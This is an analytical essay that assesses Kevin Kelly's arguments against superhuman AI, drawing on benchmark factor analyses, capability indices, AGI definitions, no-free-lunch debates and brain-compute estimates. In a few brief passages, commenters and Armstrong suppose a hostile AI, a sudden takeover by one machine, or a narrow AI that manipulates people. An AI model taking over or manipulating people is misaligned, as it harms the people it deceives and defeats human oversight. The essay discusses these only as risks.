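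The general idea behind the example is more plausible. Burkart and colleagues accept that natural selection may give a species a strong spatial memory for stored food without making it cleverer in other ways. Kelly's remark that squirrels are dim in other respects also has some support. *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a University of California, Berkeley press release on MacLean's study, reports that squirrels tended to return to the cup where they had first learned to find food, even though the food had been moved.

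### Do language models have a general factor?

Many language models have been tested on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems. Researchers can treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, and extract a general factor from the scores as they would with human test results.

Recent studies of AI models find that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in their benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounted for almost 70 per cent, though up to three factors were distinguishable from chance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work, and one factor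 accounted for 81.5 per cent. The lowest recent figure, about half, comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of 29 models that found three factors, the largest accounting for a third of the shared variation, and a later study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent. Krakauer says the later study covered 591 models.

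Most of these shares are well above the human one, so dominance is a more useful idea for language models than for people. If ten benchmarks correlate at about 0.75, as the result from Haznitrama and colleagues implies, one of two randomly chosen models will beat the other on all ten about 40% of the time. This makes language models a strong example for Felten and Russell of minds that have many abilities but can still be ranked.

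The general factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among those released in the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones, by which time there were models that reason at length before answering. But these periods contain eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer warns that four are too few to confirm a second factor.

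Krakauer has another argument for hidden specialisation. After subtracting the general factor from five benchmarks, he found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24 and that seven were negative. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so the remainders of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. With five benchmarks, that alone pushes the average correlation to about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

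### Why the scores might rise together anyway

If a company's models scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics in four successive years, and 10, 30, 50 and 70 on reading charts, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated. Yet two teams working independently, with different data and methods, could have produced these results.

Differences in release date certainly inflate the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, and warns that models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer checked how much of the general factor this explains. Release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation on each of five benchmarks. When he removed the time trend, the first component's share of the variation among the 19 models with full scores fell from 90 to 77 per cent.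 So the steady improvement of newer models explains part of the correlation, but models that score well for their date on one benchmark still tend to score well for their date on the others.

Model size also helps explain why the abilities rise together. In the 29-model study, the main factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In the later study, size explained about 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor. The models also learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly from the internet, and their makers know the popular benchmarks and work to raise scores on them. No human population has had such similar schooling or such close preparation for the tests.

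Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for each one. As evidence for the contingent world, Epoch AI points to a second, weaker dimension in the scores, called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models are better at acting as agents on a computer, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than their general level predicts, as one would expect if skills depend on where a company puts its effort. Epoch AI calls this evidence not very strong.

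The contingent world is essentially the one Kelly describes. He expects AI to be many modes of thinking that engineers build and combine. A general factor in the scores is compatible with that, though it contradicts any expectation that the resulting systems will be hard to rank against each other. An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for could help show which of the two worlds we are in, but outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on.

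### How the Epoch Capabilities Index makes one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing to the single metric that Kelly said was missing, at least for language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts that

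expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, but both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

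A computer estimates all these values together, finding the ones that best fit an incomplete table of scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable numbers, because other models and benchmarks connect them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from chess puzzles to freelance work, and puts the number of models at 264. Epoch set the arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the index's intervals, as with IQ, depends on modelling assumptions.

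Merging scores into one index hides how a model's abilities vary by field. Epoch also publishes separate indices for particular fields, and Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models have mostly scored above their general level in software and below it in mathematics. These differences are modest, and for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap in mathematics was within one point.

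More importantly, the index leaves out the sort of AI Kelly cared about most. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its own field, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score at all. Calculators and Go programs are therefore excluded. Because the general factor comes from systems that companies built to do many kinds of task, it can't refute a forecast that AI as a whole will include many narrow and alien kinds of mind.

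### Putting people on the same scale

The index measures how hard tasks are for AI systems, but the order of difficulty is different for people. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scale as the models. They ran into a contradiction because no single number can produce both orders of difficulty. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse.

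The researchers replaced the single dimension with four. As of late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, which the researchers thought reflected breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On long practical tasks, the models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The fourth dimension, older question-answering tests, reveals little about the latest models because nobody had run those tests on them. All these estimates are shaky, since only 6 per cent of the table contained scores and four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the clash that prompted the change to four dimensions doesn't depend on the estimates, and it is the kind of thing Kelly predicted.

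Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single task. People and models had to search for tokens hidden in boxes, without opening boxes that could no longer contain one. The 11 human participants did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had that record, and several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what the picture already showed. On text tasks, the top models scored within or above the human range. Across the study's tasks, only two of the ten models had difficulty under the same conditions as people.

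The most ambitious attempt to compare models with people ability by ability is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper counts a system as AGI only if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as an educated adult's. Two of the people Kelly was arguing with helped write it: Max Tegmark, whom he named, and Jaan Tallinn, who sat on the panel of nine.

"A Definition of AGI" divides intelligence into ten abilities, following the theory of human cognition that grew out of Carroll's work. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total score of 100 would mean AGI.

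| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. The table understates the unevenness, because the marks stop at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may have different gaps.

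Like any weighted sum, the total lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no ability to retain new information could still collect nine points for speed, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores in ways that penalise a serious weakness. The plain average gives GPT-5 57 per cent, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, gives it zero because one of its scores is zero.

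GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so we can rank it above GPT-4 without choosing how to weight them.

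## Are human minds general-purpose, and must a generalist lose to specialists?

Kelly's second counter-claim is that minds can't keep improving without losses, because every design gives up some abilities to gain others. Language models did improve without losses between GPT-4 and GPT-5, after his essay appeared. On The Technium, he argues that humans don't have general-purpose minds and that a machine built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

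Kelly places human intelligence "in the corner somewhere" of the space of possible minds, and thinks people are wrong to picture it at the centre with specialised minds arranged around it. He describes it as a very specific kind of intelligence that evolved to keep our species alive on this planet. But a mind's position in that space doesn't tell us how many problems it can solve. Kelly also admits that we haven't invented enough kinds of mind to see the whole space, which makes it hard to know where we are in it.

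Kelly bases his claim about machines on an engineer's maxim, "You cannot optimize every dimension." He says we could build a mind like a Swiss Army knife, but it would be only fairly good at each of its many tasks.

The maxim compares a generalist with specialists, but people who worry about AI are comparing a machine with humans. A champion decathlete would lose to the specialists in nearly every event but beat almost any spectator in all ten. Taken together, Kelly's two claims also offer little reassurance. If evolution specialised our minds for survival, his maxim implies that machines specialised for science or strategy should beat us at those.

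### Hoel's "no free lunch" principle

Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who took Kelly's side, turned the maxim into a general law. In his essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says we can define such a creature but not construct it, because a mutation that raises fitness in one environment will often, "perhaps always", lower it in others.

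He thinks a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason. No single brain or network could play perfect Go, pick out two matching pixels in the noise of a television screen, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and plan world domination. Any mind that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists that had given up some abilities to maximise others.

The superorganism has to beat every specialist in that specialist's own habitat, which is far more than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. Kaura adds in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that human civilisation is already a reasonable approximation of the superorganism. People working together have settled almost every interesting place on Earth and extracted resources that no other animal can use.

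Hoel's evidence from AI is now out of date. In 2017 he pointed out that a neural network trained on one task was notoriously bad at others. He also cited work by Julian Togelius, who designs AIs that play computer games, in which no program did well across a range of fairly similar games. In a note he later added to the essay, Hoel accepts that individual agents can now do very well at several tasks without switching between separate modules.

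In a reply to a reader on The Intrinsic Perspective, he also distinguished "superhuman intelligence", such as Einstein's compared with most people's, from "superintelligence", which he described as an all-knowing genie that improves itself without end. His principle rules out only superintelligence. By February 2023 he no longer found this reassuring. He wrote there, in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, that AGI had already arrived in a very rough form, and that it threatened human existence even if nobody could ever build a runaway superintelligence.

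### What the theorem proves

Hoel named his principle after a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that no learning or search method beats any other on average when all possible problems count equally.

A small example shows why. A program has to guess three yes-or-no answers, and it sees each answer after guessing it. The answers can form eight patterns. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three strategies, all of which guess yes first.

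| Pattern | Always guess yes | Repeat the last answer | Reverse the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes, no, yes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes, no, no | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No, yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No, yes, no | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No, no, yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No, no, no | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

No other strategy would do better. Whatever the answers so far, the next one is yes in exactly half of the patterns that still fit, so every guess has a 1/2 chance of being right, and three guesses average 1.5 correct.

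This depends on all eight patterns being equally likely. If the world has a regularity, a method that exploits it does better. Suppose answers tend to come in runs, so that three yeses and three noes each turn up 35 per cent of the time and the other six patterns 5 per cent each. Repeating the last answer then gets 2.1 right on average, while always guessing yes still gets 1.5 and reversing the last answer gets 0.9.

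Hoel knew this, and said he didn't want to rely directly on the mathematics because it covers every possibility without weighting any of them by likelihood. Kelly doesn't mention the theorem. Showing that it has little to do with our world therefore refutes François Chollet's 2017 claim that the theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence, but it doesn't refute Hoel or Kelly.

### Laplace's rule and the biased coin

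Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Chollet in December 2017 on the site of the institute, known as MIRI. His example is a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the eighteenth century, gives the chance of heads on the next flip after M heads and N tails:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives tails a chance of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails a chance of 1/6. It assumes only that the coin has a fixed bias and that every bias was equally likely to begin with.

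We can compare this with a specialist that always gives heads a chance of 0.73. The last column assumes 200 flips in which the share of heads exactly matches the bias.

| Coin's true chance of heads | Specialist's estimate | Laplace's rule after 200 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.728 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.500 |
| 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.074 |

The specialist predicts its own coin better than Laplace's rule does, but mainly during the first few flips, and it never learns to predict any other coin. Yudkowsky concludes that Laplace's rule is more general than the specialist in a straightforward sense, and that people are more general still. If a coin repeatedly lands heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule will settle on a 1/3 chance of heads for every flip, while a person will notice the pattern and predict each flip almost with certainty. The most general method he describes is Solomonoff induction,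 an ideal method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight.

None of these methods does much worse than guessing 50–50, even if the flips turn out to have no pattern. Yudkowsky wrote that generality "may not be a free lunch, but it's not all that expensive". He made the same point in reply to Chollet's claim that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky answered that being human is a much more general problem, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. He added that electrons have the same charge there and learning from experience still works.

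This is a good answer to Chollet, because it shows that one mind can be more general than another even if none is perfectly general. It is a weaker answer to Kelly, whose maxim is about limited resources. Yudkowsky counts the bad predictions a learner makes because it is more general, but not the computation it needs to make its predictions. Laplace's rule takes three additions and a division, but no computer could run Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky calls "utterly intractable". Between those extremes, a more general learner could well need much more time and memory, and a specialist could win by using less of both.

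### Are trade-offs a fact about minds or about brains?

In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura says Hoel compared the aspects of cognition to sliders that are mostly linked negatively, so that becoming more attentive might harm your memory. Hoel cited savants, who are brilliant at one thing and impaired at others. Kaura replies that in most people mental abilities rise together, and that some savants have no notable impairments. Such savants would be hard to explain if great ability in one area always had to weaken the rest.

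The correlation is weaker evidence than Kaura suggests. Households with bigger houses also tend to have more expensive cars, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, because some households have more money. Similarly, people who are healthier or better schooled could be better at everything even if each brain faces trade-offs. But if so, a machine with much more memory and speed could also be better at everything.

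Kaura also argues that many human trade-offs come from biology, such as the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal. Evolution selected us for reproducing in small groups, where being likeable could help more than being right. So even if trade-offs are unavoidable, a machine could give up abilities it doesn't need. One of Hoel's readers suggested trading the ability to throw stones accurately at mammoths for better predictions of the stock market.

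Kaura also argues that software can change modes. If a good memory interferes with creativity, a person who wants to be more creative for an afternoon can do little about it, but a program might turn one process down and another up. When a reader raised the same idea with Hoel, he didn't think software escaped the problem. He compared such proposals to strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and calling the result a tool that does everything.

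The reader's reply was better than the analogy. A sledgehammer with a hundred attachments is heavy because it has to carry all of them at once, whereas a computer needs no dedicated chess circuit and can load a chess program when it has to play. An AI that needed to play chess could write such a program and run it. A key-cutting machine is general in the same way, since it can copy a vast number of keys without containing a separate machine for each.

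Hoel suggested that specialists would outcompete a generalist. Kaura answers that a generalist can use specialists too. If people tried to defend themselves against a hostile general AI by building narrow ones, they might not know which ones they needed, and they would be slower than the AI at making sense of the results. Kaura expects somebody to build the generalist anyway, because people have large problems they can't solve by reading the output of many separate systems.

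A commenter under Kaura's post accepted that human brains aren't the best possible minds but thought that Kelly's question still mattered. The commenter argued that if a capable mind has to be a complicated assembly of partly specialised systems, developers will improve it part by part, and a single AI is less likely to pass some threshold and suddenly race ahead of everyone. The commenter granted that such AIs would still overtake us, so the argument only counts against a sudden takeover by one machine.

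### Armstrong's earlier doubt

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised a version of Kelly's objection from inside the AI risk community three years earlier. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), he asked whether he and his colleagues were overestimating the chance of general intelligence. AI researchers had expected it since the 1950s but had achieved narrow successes instead, such as programs that won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without understanding much.

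Armstrong found the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting, because nobody needs a mind that performs well in every environment, only in most. But he wondered whether some stronger result, not yet discovered, might make generalising hard even there. He illustrated the possibility with three kinds of intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and defined a mind's power as the three scores multiplied together. Suppose these three designs take equal effort to build:

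| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores favours balanced minds, yet the specialist wins because specialising requires giving up so little. Armstrong also supposed that different minds combine badly. If joining a social specialist and a spatial specialist gave scores of only 21, 21 and 5, their combined power would be 2,205, less than either had alone.

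The result depends on numbers that Armstrong made up to show what is possible. If the same effort produced a generalist with 14 in each ability, its power would be 2,744 and it would win. The useful part is the question about combining minds, which Kaura mostly doesn't address. A comment under the post gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. Someone has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and an expert on each task wouldn't know how to balance them.

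Another participant, Wei Dai, objected to Armstrong's view on the grounds that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any creature specialised for them. Wei Dai asked why evolution hadn't already filled those niches if specialists were so much easier to make. Armstrong wasn't convinced that evolution was a good guide. He suspected that even minimal understanding and planning can achieve a lot, and he noted that human society took a long time to build up its present power.

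Armstrong remained convinced that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry. His model also gives Kelly's argument little support, because if specialists do beat generalists, people would have to worry about specialists. He concluded that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow field, such as manipulating people.

### LeCun against Hassabis

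The question of whether human intelligence is general came up again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that ours only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun gave the example of chess, saying humans "suck" at it because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one of the panel of nine, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

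Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models come close to being such systems. He was also impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

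LeCun and three co-authors replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain is a universal computer in principle, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

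Both sides chose a poor test. Hassabis's is too easy, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. LeCun's is too hard, because no physically possible mind could know more than a tiny fraction of the rules that turn 300 yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer. Nearly all of those rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store a table with 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Our inability to know them therefore doesn't make us unusually narrow. A useful measure has to distinguish more general minds from less general ones, as Yudkowsky's series of predictors does.

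Kelly is right that no mind is perfectly general, but his critics don't dispute this. Kaura concedes it outright, Yudkowsky says that humans "aren't absolutely general", and Hassabis accepts that nothing finite can be. The machines they expect or fear would not need to be perfectly general.

Goldfeder and colleagues also defend Kelly's claim about machines, arguing that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on that one problem. They conclude that we should use separate AIs for tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

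The argument about infinitely many tasks proves little, because nobody needs a machine that does infinitely many things. The rest is more persuasive but has an exception. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to lose to one that only folds proteins "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each task to a different part of itself. Many large models already do something like this. Such a system would be a generalist made of specialists, which is what Kaura had in mind and is close to Kelly's own "societies of mind".

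The goal that LeCun and his co-authors propose is even harder to reconcile with Kelly's view. They want the field to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They reject the idea that a single architecture should handle every task, and expect many specialised modules. Still, while LeCun agrees with Kelly that humans are specialised, he wants to build something that could learn to outperform them at everything they do, which Kelly predicted no single entity would achieve.

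The quarrel also isn't mainly about how good today's systems are. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both men had said at Davos that current language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead Google's Gemini models, has since taken a middle position. According to The Decoder, he thinks he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, though they still can't learn from experience.

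### One system against many professionals

The best recent test of a generalist against specialists uses freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals had completed in 23 categories, including game development, architecture and product design. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

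In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The record then rose to 4.17 per cent and, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 16.1 per cent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for that model and 17.9 to 21.3 per cent for three others.

The comparison is hard on the machine because it faces a different specialist in each field. Few freelancers could animate a game character, design a building and produce an audio track to a standard that clients would pay for. Nobody has given one person the whole set of projects, but Claude Fable 5.2 probably does acceptable professional work in more of these fields than any individual human could. Kelly's maxim, applied to human specialists, held for 97.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025 and for fewer than 60 per cent thirteen months later.

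Part of the rise came from how the models were run. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, checked the work against the brief and sent it back for correction. The agents also had 24 hours per project and tools for operating a computer. This setup supports Kaura's point that a generalist can use specialised software, and fits Kelly's picture of minds made by combining parts.

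Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes physical labour, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear. They also left out back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform, so the exclusions don't all favour the machines.

The best models still fall short on other office work. Epoch AI has tested them on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although both were at the top of its capabilities index.

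In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on simulated robotics, operating a computer, reading charts, questions from many academic disciplines, and freelance projects. If gains in one field required losses in another, one model would be unlikely to lead in all of these. The results don't show a machine that is both more general and more able than people, but they give no sign that trade-offs will soon prevent one.

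Trade-offs could rule out a mind more general and more able than ours only if human minds were already at the limit where no design could gain one ability without losing another. Below that limit, abilities can improve together. A modern family car is faster, safer and more economical than one from the 1920s, though its designers faced trade-offs throughout. Kelly gives no evidence under this heading that human minds are at such a limit. One of Hoel's readers on The Intrinsic Perspective thought it fairly likely that there is no single best mind, only many good designs with different strengths, and that all of them are far more capable than ours.

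## Would human-like thinking on a computer cost too much?

Kelly's third counter-claim is that the physical material a mind runs on largely determines how it can think. On The Technium, he starts from universal computation, the principle that one general-purpose computer can carry out any process that another can. He thinks Singularitans rely on this principle when they expect to put human minds in silicon. He accepts it for a machine with unlimited time and memory, but real machines have neither, and in real life a slow answer can be fatal. Kelly infers that two very different machines can't be equivalent in real time, so equivalent thinking needs "equivalent substrates", meaning the same kind of physical material.

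He then claims that a very human-like thought process needs very human-like wet tissue. Engineers might one day build artificial brains from neurons, but the cost would be huge. The closer the tissue came to a human brain, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead, which takes nine months. Kelly adds that we think with our whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system, so a close copy of human thought would need a copy of the body too.

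The comparison with a baby understates the cost of a human worker. After nine months of pregnancy, a child still needs about twenty years of care and schooling before doing an adult's work, and nobody can copy the adult. A program may cost billions to develop, but each further copy costs only the hardware and electricity to run it. The gut has a few hundred million neurons, under 1 per cent of the brain's 86 billion, so including it would add little to the cost if cost depends on the number of neurons.

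### What Church and Turing did in 1936

Kelly dates the "Church-Turing hypothesis" to 1950, but the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately published the work behind it in 1936. Turing's 1950 paper was about whether machines can think. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, could work out anything a person could by following fixed rules with unlimited pencil and paper. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, but every precise definition mathematicians have proposed covers the same set of problems.

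Turing also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other Turing machine if given a description of that machine. Kelly's wording, "Given infinite tape [memory] and time, all computation is equivalent", is closer to this theorem than to the thesis.

Kelly is right that neither result implies a fast silicon mind, since neither is about speed. They also don't show that a brain is a kind of computer unless we assume that a computer could calculate whatever the brain physically does. Kelly grants that assumption.

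But the word "infinite" misleads Kelly. Turing's tape has no fixed end so that the machine never runs out, yet any calculation that finishes uses a finite length of tape and a finite number of steps. A brain is finite and lives for a finite time, so a computer wouldn't need infinite memory to imitate one. The question is how much memory and speed would be enough.

### How much slower is an imitation?

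Computer scientists have proved limits on the slowdown. If a Turing machine finishes a task in T steps, a suitable universal machine can imitate it in at most about

c × T × log₂ T

steps, where c depends on the machine it imitates but not on the length of the task. For a million steps the logarithm is about 20, and for a billion it is about 30, so the penalty grows very slowly.

Other ordinary computer designs can also imitate each other with a slowdown that is at worst polynomial, not exponential. If a task takes 100 steps, a polynomial such as the square gives 10,000 steps, while an exponential such as 2¹⁰⁰ gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰, more than any computer could complete. Quantum computers are the likely exception, because ordinary computers seem unable to imitate them efficiently. A few researchers have proposed that the brain uses quantum effects to think, but this is a minority view.

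Even within these limits, an imitation can take a lot of computing time. A hundredfold slowdown doesn't matter in theory, but a machine that slow couldn't drive a car, so Kelly is right to insist on real time. But he wrongly concludes that, because different materials run at different speeds, only the same material will do. A faster machine can make up for the slowdown. Laptops run games written for 1980s consoles at full speed, though their chips are quite different. A brain is much harder to imitate, because billions of neurons work at once, but engineers can use many processors in parallel, and signals travel far faster in chips than in nerves.

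In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura takes Kelly to mean that only a biological brain could run human reasoning with resources that grow polynomially. Kelly doesn't say how the required resources would grow. He shows that imitating human thinking on a computer takes some resources, but he would need numbers to show that it takes too many, and the essay gives none.

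### Copying a brain or doing its work

The numbers depend on what people want the computer to do, and Kelly runs together three aims:

- **Copying a brain:** the machine goes through the same internal steps as a biological brain.
- **Thinking in a human way:** the machine reasons, remembers and makes mistakes by the same kinds of process as people, without copying anyone.
- **Doing the work:** the machine gets results as good as people's by any method.

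In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) illustrates this with a builder who wants to cross a river with a brick bridge and can study only an old steel one. The builder can sensibly ask whether 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the old bridge's job. But asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to makes no sense until someone says which of its properties matter.

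Kelly's argument is about copying brains and thinking in a human way. Kaura concedes that copying a brain exactly, with all its noise and redundancy, would probably be inefficient, but doesn't think anyone can be confident that the difficulty can't be overcome. Kaura's main reply is that AI risk depends only on whether a machine can do the work, since it could be dangerous without thinking as a human does.

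That reply succeeds, and Kelly's own essay supports it. He expects large AIs on silicon to be unlike us, and sees this not "as a bug but rather as a feature". If so, the cost of human-like thought is no reason to expect weak machines. Kelly's cost argument counts only against the forecast that engineers will copy human minds into computers and then speed them up. He isn't consistent even about that. His list of possible minds begins with a mind like ours that answers faster, which he calls the easiest AI mind to imagine, and also includes a mind that becomes immortal by moving from platform to platform.

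Some people who work on copying brains hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. If the cost argument is right, it may even be bad news, because human-like minds would be too expensive and developers would build cheaper, alien ones.

### How much computing does the brain's work take?

Researchers usually measure this in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. The most common one counts signals between neurons. Max Tegmark, one of the five people Kelly named as worried, gave a simple version in 2017:

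10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 1 signal per second = 10¹⁵

At one operation per signal, that comes to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Another method is to scale up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, takes 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Physics also sets a rough upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits per second.

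Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 per cent. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the right software might be very hard to create.

Copying the brain's inner workings could take far more computing power. Carlsmith cites 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for different levels of detail.

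| What the computer reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ |
| The brain's chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

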